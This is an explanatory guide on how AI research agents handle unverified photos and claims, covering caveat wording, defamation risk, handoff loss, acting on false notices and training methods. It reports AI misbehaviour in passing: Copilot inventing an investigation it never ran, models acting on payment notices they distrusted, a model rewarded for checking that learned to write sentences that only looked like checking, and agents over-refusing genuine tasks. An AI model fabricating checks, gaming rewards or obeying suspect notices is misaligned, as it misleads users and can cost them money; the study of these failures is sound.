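Anthropic relies more on general principles of honesty. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude models to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have, and not to create false impressions through "technically true statements", selective emphasis or misleading implication. By that standard, an accurate attribution isn't enough if the agent expects the reader to take it as confirmation, as many readers did with reports of Lil Tay's death.

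Both companies also treat excessive caution as a fault. Askell and Carlsmith say unnecessary caveats make Claude annoying and less useful, and they call deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice". OpenAI announced in March 2026 that an update to one of its models would reduce unnecessary caveats. Such updates could also remove useful caveats, so developers should retest an agent's caveats after changing its model.

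Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) counts search results as "conversational inputs", which Claude should judge by their source. Claude should trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but be sceptical of unreliable websites. Askell and Carlsmith add that Anthropic might issue more specific guidance on weighing search results. The general principle leaves Claude to judge the hard cases, which are pages of unknown reliability.

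### When repeating a claim can be libel

Attributing a claim to someone else gives little legal protection. In English law, someone who repeats a defamatory claim is generally treated as if they had made it. To defend the claim as true, they must prove what it alleges, not just that someone else said it. American law has a similar rule about republishing, but a claimant must also show fault. A public figure must show that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Both systems have exceptions, such as fair reports of court proceedings, and English law has a defence for publication in the public interest.

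Courts have begun to apply defamation law to AI answers, with mixed results. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised this was wrong and never published it. The judge gave weight to the warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and found that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor damage to himself. The warnings carried weight partly because this reader was already suspicious, so a general warning would be a poor defence for a briefing whose reader expects the agent to have checked the facts.

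A Hamburg court was stricter in September 2025. After Grok falsely claimed that taxpayers funded the German campaign group Campact, the court treated the claim as xAI's own and issued a preliminary order against xAI, which makes Grok. In another 2025 case, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over an AI Overview that wrongly stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River.

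In all three cases, the complaint was that the system itself had produced a false claim. The cases therefore give limited guidance on an agent that accurately repeats someone else's accusation, which is where the repetition rule matters most.

Suppose the Eastmere agent finds an anonymous comment alleging that a named contractor faked its inspections of the flood wall. The agent should leave the comment out of the briefing, because it wouldn't help the user decide where to drive, and adding "according to a resident" might be no safer than making the accusation directly. If the user is investigating the wall, the agent can say it found an unsupported allegation about the inspections, without naming the contractor, and suggest looking for the inspection records.

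### Wording the doubt

Journalists have argued for years about the phrase "cannot be independently verified". The Tow Center found that some newsrooms used it as standard, particularly for footage from Syria. Staff there saw it as a way to be honest with the audience or to protect themselves against a mistake. AP had stopped using it, and a 2013 report for the BBC Trust, the BBC's governing body at the time, advised against it. Some journalists complained that the phrase made their checking look inadequate and hid the work they had done.

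The critics have the better argument, at least for agents. "Unverified" can mean that nobody looked, or that someone made five checks and one came back unclear. The reader needs to know which. Four habits make a caveat more useful:

- **Name the source as exactly as the evidence allows.** "A photo posted in a community group at 5:40 a.m." is better than "a photo circulating online", and "reports say" is worse than either.
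- **Say what was checked and what wasn't.** Trusting News, which advises newsrooms, tells journalists to explain how they verified an image, because anyone can claim to have verified one. "I found no older copy, but I don't know who took it" gives the reader something to weigh.
- **Never claim a check that didn't run.** Copilot's invented investigation of the Myanmar photo is the extreme case. A milder version is writing "no older copy exists" when the search only failed to find one. The software can help by building this part of the note from its log of completed tool calls.
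- **Put the caveat beside the item.** OpenAI lets a model put a qualifier near the doubtful part or at the end of the answer. Near the doubtful part is better for media, since many readers stop early and a picture attracts attention before the text does.

The verb used to attribute a statement can also suggest whether it is true. "Admitted" and "revealed" imply that it is, whereas "said" doesn't. "Claimed" can sound like an accusation of lying, so an agent should avoid using it for only one side of a dispute.

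OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. That is sensible for most briefings, because a figure such as "75% likely to be genuine" would suggest a calculation that the agent hasn't made. But people interpret words differently. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which uses "very likely" for a chance above 90%. Many took it to mean a much lower chance. For an unverified photo, the agent can mostly avoid the problem by describing the missing evidence instead of choosing between "likely" and "probably".

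### How readers respond

Expressing doubt can help people make better decisions. Kim, Liao and colleagues (*"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more of their own answers right. Impersonal doubts such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. People still accepted some wrong answers despite the caveats.

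Precise doubts also seem to reduce trust less than vague ones. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a statistic reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. The experiments used statistics such as unemployment figures, so the result may not fully apply to photos, but it suggests that "the date is unknown" would reduce a reader's trust less than "some details remain uncertain".

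Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. An agent that links to the page where it found the Eastmere photo may therefore make the photo look better supported, even though the link proves only that the page exists. The agent should describe the link, for example as "the earliest copy I found".

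Labels can also mislead readers into doubting true claims. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true and even when humans had written them. The label "false" had about three times the effect. If an agent reports that a detector flagged a photo, some readers will conclude that the event didn't happen, so the agent should also say whether other evidence suggests it did.

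Labelling some false items can make people more willing to share the false items left unlabelled. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) call this *The Implied Truth Effect*. In one of their experiments, people who saw no labels were willing to share about 30% of false headlines. Another group, who saw a "false" label on some of the false headlines, were willing to share only 16% of the labelled ones but 36% of the unlabelled ones. The problem disappeared when the researchers also labelled some true headlines as true. In their other experiment, which measured belief instead of sharing, the effect was small.

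Readers can reasonably treat a missing label as evidence that an item is true if somebody has checked every item. Suppose 50 of 100 items are false, and a checker who looked at all 100 labelled 25 of the false ones. Of the 75 unlabelled items, 50 are true, so an unlabelled item has a 67% chance of being true. But if the checker only looked at the items that got a label, readers can infer much less from the lack of a label on the others.

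An agent can easily create the same false impression if it checks the Eastmere photo and adds a detailed caveat, but never checks the clip beside it. The clip will then seem to have been verified. The agent should state the status of each item that matters, including those it has confirmed. A few words are enough, such as "The council's website confirms the road closures."

This could produce the clutter that both AI companies are trying to remove. The agent can limit it by stating confirmed facts with their source in the same sentence, writing longer notes only for items that might change what the user does, and leaving out doubtful items that wouldn't.

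### The Eastmere paragraph

Here is a bad version of the agent's paragraph:

> Eastmere hospital was under water last night after the town's flood wall failed, as dramatic photos confirm. "We were told the wall would hold," the mayor admitted this morning. Some details could not be independently verified.

The agent has turned one uncredited photo of one entrance into several photos of a flooded hospital. It has stated that the wall failed, apparently because the quotation seems to imply it. It has also identified the speaker as the mayor, and the word "admitted" makes him sound guilty of something. The caveat at the end doesn't specify which details are in doubt.

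An overcautious version fails for a different reason:

> There are unconfirmed claims about flooding in Eastmere. Images and quotations online may not be authentic, and AI-generated content is common after disasters. I suggest checking official sources.

The flooding isn't in doubt, since there was an official warning and the council has closed roads. This version adds a needless caveat to the most useful fact in the briefing and leaves the user to do the work they asked the agent to do.

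A better version uses what the agent found:

> Eastmere flooded overnight. An official flood warning went out at 11 p.m., and the council's website lists the roads that are closed. I couldn't find out whether the hospital is open to visitors. Its website has no statement, so it's worth phoning before you travel. A photo posted in a community group at 5:40 a.m. shows water at what appears to be the hospital's east entrance. I found no older copy of the photo, but I don't know who took it or whether it shows last night's flood. Checks for AI generation were inconclusive. In a 20-second clip posted at 6:20 a.m., a man whom the uploader identifies as the mayor says, "We were told the wall would hold." The mayor gave a briefing this morning in what appears to be the same room. I found no full recording and no comment from his office, and the websites quoting him may all have used this clip.

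This version is about four times as long as the bad one, which will be too long for some users. If the user only wants to know whether to drive to the hospital, the agent should keep the first paragraph and one sentence about the photo, including the doubt about it. The agent can leave out the clip, because nothing the mayor said about the wall would change the route.

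## Handing material to other agents and acting on it

Many research systems divide the work, so the agent that examined the Eastmere photo may not be the one that writes to the user. The doubt about the photo could then disappear like this:

1. The first agent traces the photo and notes: "Posted in a community group at 5:40 a.m. The place matches the hospital's east entrance. Photographer and date unknown."
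2. A second agent has to fit the night's findings into a few lines. It writes: "Photo shows flooding at hospital's east entrance (date unconfirmed)."
3. A third agent sees only that summary and writes in the report: "Flooding reached the hospital's east entrance overnight."
4. Someone publishes the report, and the next agent to search for the flood finds a page that states this as fact.

Each agent only shortened or tidied what it received. The third agent couldn't have restored the missing details, because it never saw the photo or the first note.

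### What summaries drop

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that make a finding sound broader: dropping a quantity, moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a result into a recommendation. For example, "the drug helped 60% of patients in the trial" might become "the drug helps patients".

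Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, and 80 when the prompt included an instruction to avoid inaccuracies. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. In a comparison on full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they contained broad conclusions.

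All these models are old, and a change of tense is often harmless. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and measured doubt more directly in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and a sixth model judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. In one case, a radiologist listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and Qwen3's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

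Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models had the problem too. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote scientific findings as news, it changed the certainty of 56% of them, raising it more often than lowering it. GPT-5.4 changed 46%, but mostly made them less certain, which is also a fault if the evidence was good.

Instructions helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty, the share of news sentences with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%, and increases in certainty became about as common as decreases. Changing the model's randomness setting is no substitute. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at the least random setting, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty.

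### What happens along a chain

If each summary kept 80% of the caveats it received, three summaries in a row would keep 0.8³, or 51%. Losses in real chains are less regular. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% of them sounded more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. Belem and colleagues found that most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first rewrite, so a single handoff can cause most of the distortion.

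Agents drop more of the qualifiers attached to facts when a handoff has a tight word limit. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied privacy in handoffs between agents. Its scenarios contained facts that the next agent needed and qualifiers on those facts, such as "for the coordinator only" or "not confirmed". Each kind was scored on how well it survived, from 0 for lost to 1 for intact. GPT-5-mini's ordinary handoffs scored 0.99 for facts and 0.95 for qualifiers. With a maximum of 25 words, facts still scored above 0.99, but qualifiers fell to 0.69. A flagship model under the same word limit scored 0.98 for facts and 0.53 for qualifiers.

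Most of those phrases restricted who could see a fact, so the scores don't show how often "date unknown" would disappear. The study did find that clearer wording helped. GPT-5-mini disclosed sensitive information in 44 of 48 cases when it came with no advice, in 35 when it came with the vague advice to "use discretion", and in two when the note plainly called it confidential. By analogy, "do not say this photo shows last night's flood" should work better than "treat with caution", though the study didn't test doubts of this kind.

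*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, agents that copied passages from single pages made mistakes in 4% of the passages sampled, while agents that combined several pages into notes made mistakes in 71% of sentences. Even so, 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the agent that wrote the report, and most of those were missing or incomplete citations. In some cases a search agent made up a claim and the later agents passed it on faithfully.

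Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's report-writing agent the original passages instead of the notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The gain is only slightly larger than the standard error of either figure, so it could be due to chance, but the change is easy to make. An agent handling media can do the equivalent by passing on the image file and the original post along with any summary.

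### When the report comes back as a source

An AI system can later retrieve a report that it wrote and published. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this in *RAG Collapse*. A model answered a question from web pages, then rewrote its answer as an article without the citations. The researchers added the article to the pages the model would read in the next round, or replaced those pages with it. In 80% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. When the question was about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, one name appeared in half the answers at first and in all of them within five rounds, while another common name disappeared.

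Druck and Smith work for a marketing firm, and their questions were requests for recommendations or advice rather than facts. They also added no new human-written articles during the simulations, so the 80% figure is not a forecast for news. The more relevant finding is that models cited their own articles disproportionately, even after the researchers controlled for quality. An agent that publishes its reports should keep a list of them so that it never counts its own work as corroboration.

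The same loop can occur within one research task. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that errors often emerge when an agent repeatedly reuses weakly supported claims as evidence.

### A record that travels with the item

A model may identify a claim as weak and still omit that when it passes the claim on. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 scenarios in which several web pages repeat a claim from one weak origin, such as a forum post whose author admitted guessing. When asked directly, GPT-4o identified the weakness in 97 of them. It then wrote a short briefing on each scenario and answered from the briefing without seeing the pages again. In 76 of the 100 answers, it presented the claim as established. When the briefing also included GPT-4o's own label for the origin, the number fell to three.

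Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that this can happen because an agent that barely preferred one answer may send exactly the same text as an agent that was sure of it. They also argue that adding a confidence score isn't enough, because the next agent can't tell from a number what is wrong or how to fix it. A score of 0.6 for the Eastmere photo wouldn't show that the date is the problem. They propose passing on part of the model's internal state, but people can't read that, and the receiving model has to be able to use it. For a photo, the agent can simply write down what is missing.

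Content credentials are already a record inside the file, but they cover how someone made and edited it, not what the agent checked. The agent needs to keep its own record as well. For the Eastmere photo, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Item | Photo 1, with a saved copy of the file and the post |
| Address | Link to the post in the community group |
| Retrieved | 8:10 a.m. on the morning after the flood |
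| Claimed origin | Eastmere hospital, last night, according to the caption |
| Established origin | Online since at least 5:40 a.m.; place matches the east entrance; photographer and date not established |
| Independent sources | One at most |
| Checks run | Two reverse image searches: no older copy found. Street-level pictures: match. Content credentials and SynthID: none found. One AI detector: 62%, inconclusive. Hospital website: no statement. |
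| Open questions | Who took it? Does it show last night's flood? Has anyone altered it? |
| Permitted wording | "A photo posted in a community group at 5:40 a.m. shows water at what appears to be the hospital's east entrance. I don't know who took it or whether it shows last night's flood." |
| Permitted use | May appear in a briefing with this wording. Do not cancel, book, pay or send anything because of it without asking the user. |

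The separate rows for claimed and established origin prevent the common mistake of copying a caption into a "location" field, where it looks like a finding. A later agent can paste the permitted wording instead of rewriting the caveat. If that agent has room for only one sentence about the photo and the caveat won't fit, it should leave the photo out.

Jiao and colleagues provide the best evidence that such a record can work. They had Claude Opus 4.8 label the origin of each claim once, then gave four cheaper models the labels along with a briefing. Those models presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 sound ones. Labels written as a fixed English sentence worked as well as labels in a structured data field. When the briefings instead described in free prose how well grounded each claim was, the models still avoided the weak claims but added doubts to 40 of the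 sound ones.

Later agents can also believe a wrong record. When Jiao and colleagues used a poor labeller, the cheaper models accepted the weak claim in 159 of the 164 cases where the label was wrong. The strongest available model should therefore fill in the record, even if cheaper ones write the report. The test used invented claims and only one claim per handoff, so agents could still mix up the records in a report with 30 items.

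A later agent can also recheck parts of the record. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that stores each claim with the type of evidence and its exact location in the source. Software fetches the source again and compares exact values. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model sees only the claim and the cited passage. The system also keeps rejected claims. In the Eastmere case, a rejected claim such as "no older copy exists" would stop another agent from drawing the same conclusion from the same empty search.

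*WeAgent-MMGenEdit* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for a different task that keeps unchecked pictures apart from checked ones. The agent makes images that require outside knowledge, such as an infographic with real people in it. It stores every picture it retrieves, receives or makes with a permanent identifier and a note of its provenance, and later steps refer to the picture by that identifier. Retrieved pictures start as candidates. A separate copy of the model then inspects the pictures themselves to answer specific questions about them, and the agent treats only those that pass as verified references.

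"Verified" has a narrower meaning there than in a newsroom. The check can confirm that a picture seems to show the right building, but not when someone took it. A news agent that used the same design would need a separate status for each open question, because a single "verified" mark on the Eastmere photo would not show that only its location had passed the check.

### Acting on notices a model distrusts

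Some agents can also send messages, change calendars and make payments, so a false item can do harm before anyone reads a report. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's doubts stop it from acting. They wrote 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for payments or login details, and 117 announced changes to times, places or procedures.

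Each of five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, a user then asked the model to do what the notice required. The model could use simulated tools to submit a form, pay, send a message or add a calendar event. An action counted as harmful if the tool call was complete and contained the harmful details. The table gives the results in percent. "Despite distrust" covers only false notices the model had rated 3 or lower.

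| Model | Harmful, no rating asked | Harmful, rating first | Harmful despite distrust | Harmful, with forewarning | Genuine tasks done | Genuine, with forewarning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 75 | 63 | 53 | 96 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 | 83 | 73 | 79 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97 | 72 | 67 | 52 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48 | 29 | 27 | 7 | 89 | 48 |

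The models acted on between 27% and 99% of the notices they had called untrustworthy. Four of the five models did act more often on notices they rated as more trustworthy. But adding spelling mistakes and urgent language to make a notice look more like a scam lowered the average rating by almost a full point and harmful actions by only 5 percentage points.

The models may have acted because the user had asked for the specific action, sometimes repeating an account number and a one-time code. To test this, Kanaan and colleagues ran a version in which the user forwarded the notice, listed the details and asked the model to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and actions on distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%. The specific request therefore explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. The models also completed fewer genuine tasks, by a similar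 proportion, so they had become less active rather than better at telling the notices apart.

Another defence, which applies only to Gemini, is that some of the actions were minor. Gemini refused every false request for payment or login details but acted on 48% of the notices about times, places and procedures, although it rated those only 1.7 on average. A wrong calendar entry is easy to delete, and the model had no way to check the new time. The other four models carried out between 34% and 99% of the payment and login requests.

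The same pattern appeared with 204 real attacks taken from fact-checking archives and scam text messages. The four open-weight models acted on 65% to 99% of the ones they distrusted.

### What asking for a rating changes

Rating each item was part of the test, but it also made the models less likely to take harmful actions. When Kanaan and colleagues left the rating out, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, with increases of 27 points for notices about payments and login details and 7 for the other notices. Developers can therefore reduce harmful actions by having an agent rate an item before acting on it. Tests that ask for a rating first will also make an agent look safer than it is when nobody asks for one.

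The forewarning was a short message before the task. It described urgent deadlines, account checks and fees as common in fraud, and included the instruction "Verify any such claim through an independent official channel before acting." The forewarning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. Longer messages with examples of misleading notices were no more effective.

For Gemini, the forewarning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the genuine tasks carried out from 89% to 48%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many notices are false. Among 1,000 notices of which 50 are false, the forewarning would prevent 11 harmful actions and block about 390 genuine tasks. It would be worthwhile only if a harmful action were at least 35 times as bad as a missed task, which may be true of emptying a bank account but not of a wrong meeting room. If half the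 notices were false, a harmful action would need to be only about twice as bad as a missed task for the forewarning to be worthwhile.

The test may exaggerate this drawback. The forewarning included an instruction to verify each claim, but the models had no tools for doing so. An agent that could look up the organisation's number or open its official website might have completed many of those genuine tasks.

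### What fine-tuning changes

Kanaan and colleagues also trained two of the models further on 249 false notices, for which the correct reply was to take no action, and 249 genuine ones, for which it was to do the task. A control version learned from genuine notices only. This table shows the results in percent, with harmful actions measured on the 204 real attacks:

| Model and test | Harmful, original | Harmful, control | Harmful, trained to refuse | Genuine tasks done, trained to refuse |
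| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, rating first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 | 83.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 | 99.0 |

When the model also gave a rating first, training worked far better than the warnings. Without the rating, much of the protection disappeared, and Llama's results varied so much between three training runs that the improvement could be due to chance. The control result is a warning for developers, because training only on genuine tasks made both models more likely to carry out the attacks.

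Four of the five models tested are small open-weight ones, and the trained versions used the same four tools in training and testing, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest agents of late 2026. Gemini's results are the closest guide to those agents. It detected obvious fraud but still acted on ordinary-looking notices that it didn't judge to be true.

### When to stop and ask the user

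An agent that is unsure about an item can ask the user instead of acting on it or ignoring it. Asking, like any other check that would resolve the doubt, is worthwhile when its burden is smaller than the expected loss from either of those choices.

Suppose the Eastmere user has an appointment at the hospital that afternoon and has told the agent to "sort out anything the flood affects". The chance that the photo is false is about 25%. Cancelling the appointment needlessly would do 40 units of harm, because the next free date is months away, and a wasted journey would do 10. The expected harm is therefore 10 from cancelling and 7.5 from doing nothing. Asking the user first would do only 1 unit of harm, so it is clearly better. The case for asking is even stronger because a flooded entrance doesn't mean the hospital has cancelled appointments.

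An agent doesn't need to ask if the action is justified without the doubtful item. The council has listed the closed roads, so the agent can plan a route around them whether or not the photo is real. It can also take steps that are easy to undo, such as drafting a message or adding a reminder to phone the hospital. It should stop before relying on an unresolved item to pay, give out login details, cancel something, post publicly or alert other people.

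An agent sometimes needs to check with the user even after receiving an instruction. In *Beyond Belief*, the users' requests repeated details from the false notices, so the requests were not evidence that the notices were true. The agent should ask whether the user knows about the matter from another source, and look up any phone number or payment address independently instead of taking it from the notice.

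When an agent asks the user how to act on unverified media, it should ask a question the user can answer. The user can't answer "Is this photo real?" because they know less about the photo than the agent does. It would be better to say, "You have an appointment at Eastmere hospital at 2 p.m. The only sign of flooding there is a photo I couldn't date, and the hospital's website has no statement. I haven't cancelled anything. Would you like to phone them first?"

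If the user is asleep or away, the agent should wait and put the question at the top of its report, unless waiting would be more dangerous than acting. An agent working for another agent should send the question up the chain with the item's record. That agent can supply evidence, but its approval doesn't count as the user's, particularly if it has read only a summary.

Kanaan and colleagues counted only completed tool calls, so a sensible question about a genuine notice scored the same as a refusal. In some of the genuine tasks that Gemini failed to complete after the forewarning, it may have asked a question that a real user could have answered in seconds.

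## Training agents to check and report sources well

A developer can improve how an agent handles items like the Eastmere photo through prompt instructions, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Prompt instructions cost almost nothing. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of good handling, and it takes a few thousand of them. Reinforcement learning usually costs the most. The model attempts each task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common.

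### Instructions in the prompt

*DRNOISE* (2026) shows how much the wording of an instruction matters. GPT-5.4 searched a closed collection of documents to answer 100 questions, such as which supplier had both a current safety certificate and on-time deliveries for all of March. No document stated the answer, but the agent could work it out from the records, and got 81 right. When the testers added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer, the agent got 12 right.

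A general instruction to verify the evidence raised the score from 12 to 28. Two versions that were more specific, explaining how a summary differs from the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. The testers wrote those two knowing which trap the agent would face, so a prompt for the open web will probably help less. But for Eastmere, "treat the caption as a claim, and look for evidence of the date that didn't come from the caption" should still work better than "check your sources".

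GPT-5.4 already had most of the ability it needed. When the testers gave it all the records at once along with the false document, it got 91 right. When it had to search, it stopped early, averaging 4.5 searches compared with 7.1 when there was no false document.

Even a one-sentence warning can help. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave false passages to groups of three AI agents that debated a question and then voted. Telling the agents that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and didn't significantly lower it when the passage was true. The fraud warning that made Gemini skip genuine tasks did much more harm, perhaps because the debating agents had to choose an answer and Gemini didn't have to act. Adding a separate agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote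 never raised accuracy, because the other agents had already settled on their answers.

### Fine-tuning on examples of good searching

The most useful study of examples is by Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*. They took 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had got wrong. AI models compared each pair of search records, listed what the successful one did differently, and merged the lists into four behaviours:

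- **Information verification:** checking a result against other sources and citing evidence while reasoning.
- **Authority evaluation:** noticing when sources conflict and working out which is more credible.
- **Adaptive search:** changing the search strategy in response to earlier results.
- **Error recovery:** recognising and correcting an earlier mistake.

This comparison alone is weak evidence that the four behaviours cause success. All the successes came from one model and all the failures from another, so some of the behaviours could just be typical of Gemini. The training experiment that followed is better evidence.

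Jin and colleagues had Gemini attempt each training question ten times, and an AI judge marked which behaviours appeared in each record. They kept only records that showed all four and fine-tuned two small models on them. Then they used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For comparison, they repeated the process with randomly chosen records, with records that ended in a right answer, and with no fine-tuning at all. This table gives the final scores, in percent, averaged over three tests of web research:

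| Records used for fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| Random | 18.4 | 17.2 |
| Right final answer | 20.0 | 17.4 |
| All four behaviours | 22.3 | 19.9 |

(The paper prints 13.3 for Llama with right-answer records, but the three scores behind it average 17.4.)

Choosing records for behaviour improved on plain reinforcement learning by 60% for Qwen and 37% for Llama, but by only 6% to 7% on seven sets of questions that require combining several facts. Straight after fine-tuning, Qwen did slightly better with the right-answer records (12.6%) than with the behaviour records (11.8%), but the order reversed during reinforcement learning.

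One version of Qwen learned only from records that showed all four behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. It scored 23.5%, surprisingly close to the 23.6% scored by a version that learned from records with the same behaviours and right answers. The final answer is a poor guide to which searches are worth imitating, because a good search can fail when the web doesn't contain the answer, and a careless one can succeed by luck.

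Records with all four behaviours were also longer, averaging 6.8 steps compared with 3.9 for the right-answer records, so some of the gain may come from learning to keep searching. Teaching information verification alone gave 17.4%, while the same amount of data with all four behaviours gave 19.7%.

A developer shouldn't throw away careful investigations of unverified media that end without a verdict. But the final report still matters, so if a careful search ends with "this photo confirms the flood" and the photo is false, the developer should keep the search steps and rewrite the report. Jin and colleagues scored only whether answers were right, so their study can't show how well the trained models would express doubt.

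### What a reward for right answers misses

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, checked 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant. All had passed a correctness test, so they would have earned full reward. But in 33.2% of them, several links led back to the same origin, and another 12.5% ignored a conflict between the sources.

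A model also gets the same reward for an answer it remembered from training as for one it drew from evidence, as *SOAR* (2026) points out. *STAMP* (2026) adds that every step usually gets the same reward, so a pointless search gets as much credit as the one that found the evidence. This may help explain why checking became rarer when Jin and colleagues trained Qwen with plain reinforcement learning. Authority evaluation fell from 18% of its searches to 10%, and error recovery from 40% to 11%.

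Rewarding the behaviours directly can make them more frequent without improving the agent's answers. Jin and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward for each of the four behaviours in a search. Information verification rose from 28% to 67% of searches and error recovery from 40% to 87%. But the model had apparently learned to write sentences that looked like checking. On GAIA, one of the three web tests, it scored only 7.8%, compared with 16.3% after plain reinforcement learning (11.7% in the study's main results).

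Zhao and colleagues had more success with a reward for how well an answer uses its sources. They trained a small model to read the question, the retrieved documents and the answer, and to put a series of questions to the answer's main claim:

1. Does it cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources have separate origins?
4. If the sources conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
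5. Does the answer say which source supports which side or, if the sources agree, claim no more than they do?
6. If there is a conflict, does the answer weigh the sources' authority, date and consistency?

An answer's score is the number of the first question it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. Training another small model with this score as its only reward raised the average score of its answers to 512 questions from 2.83 to 4.19, according to a separate, stronger judge. The share of answers scoring 5 or more rose from 19% to 40%.

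Most of the early failures disappeared, but the share of answers that failed the third question rose from 24% to 34%. Many answers that had once cited nothing now cited several pages with one origin. Some of these answers may have been as good as possible, because no honest answer can pass the third question if all the documents come from one source. Training for higher scores might then teach a model to present copies as independent reports, so developers should look closely at high scores on such cases. The reward also measures only how an answer uses its sources, so a false answer can still score 7 if every retrieved page is wrong.

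### Rewarding "I don't know"

If training gives an agent no reward for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, the agent loses nothing by guessing. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to reward a search agent for declining to answer, and most of them failed.

Fine-tuning on examples of refusals had little effect. Raising their share of the training examples from 10% to 30% left the refusal rate at 11% to 13%. A fixed reward for declining during reinforcement learning led to too many refusals. With 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and just 0.05 for declining, an agent without earlier fine-tuning declined 99.9% of questions. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and favours the best. When every attempt to answer fails, declining scores highest, and because the method rescales the scores within each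 group, even a lead of 0.05 can have a large effect on training.

Zhang and colleagues got better results when the reward for declining depended on the question. They measured how often an earlier version of the agent answered each question correctly, called that share *p*, and set the reward at 1 − *p*^0.2. Declining a question that the earlier version got right half the time earned 0.13, and declining one it got right 5% of the time earned 0.45. The reward also fell whenever the agent declined more often than expected. For an agent that had already learned from examples how to search, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 28% of the total, while right answers fell only from 55% to 53%.

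Developers can also penalise wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a scheme from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above *t*. If *t* is 90%, a wrong answer scores −9. A developer could set *t* higher for accusations against named people than for road closures.

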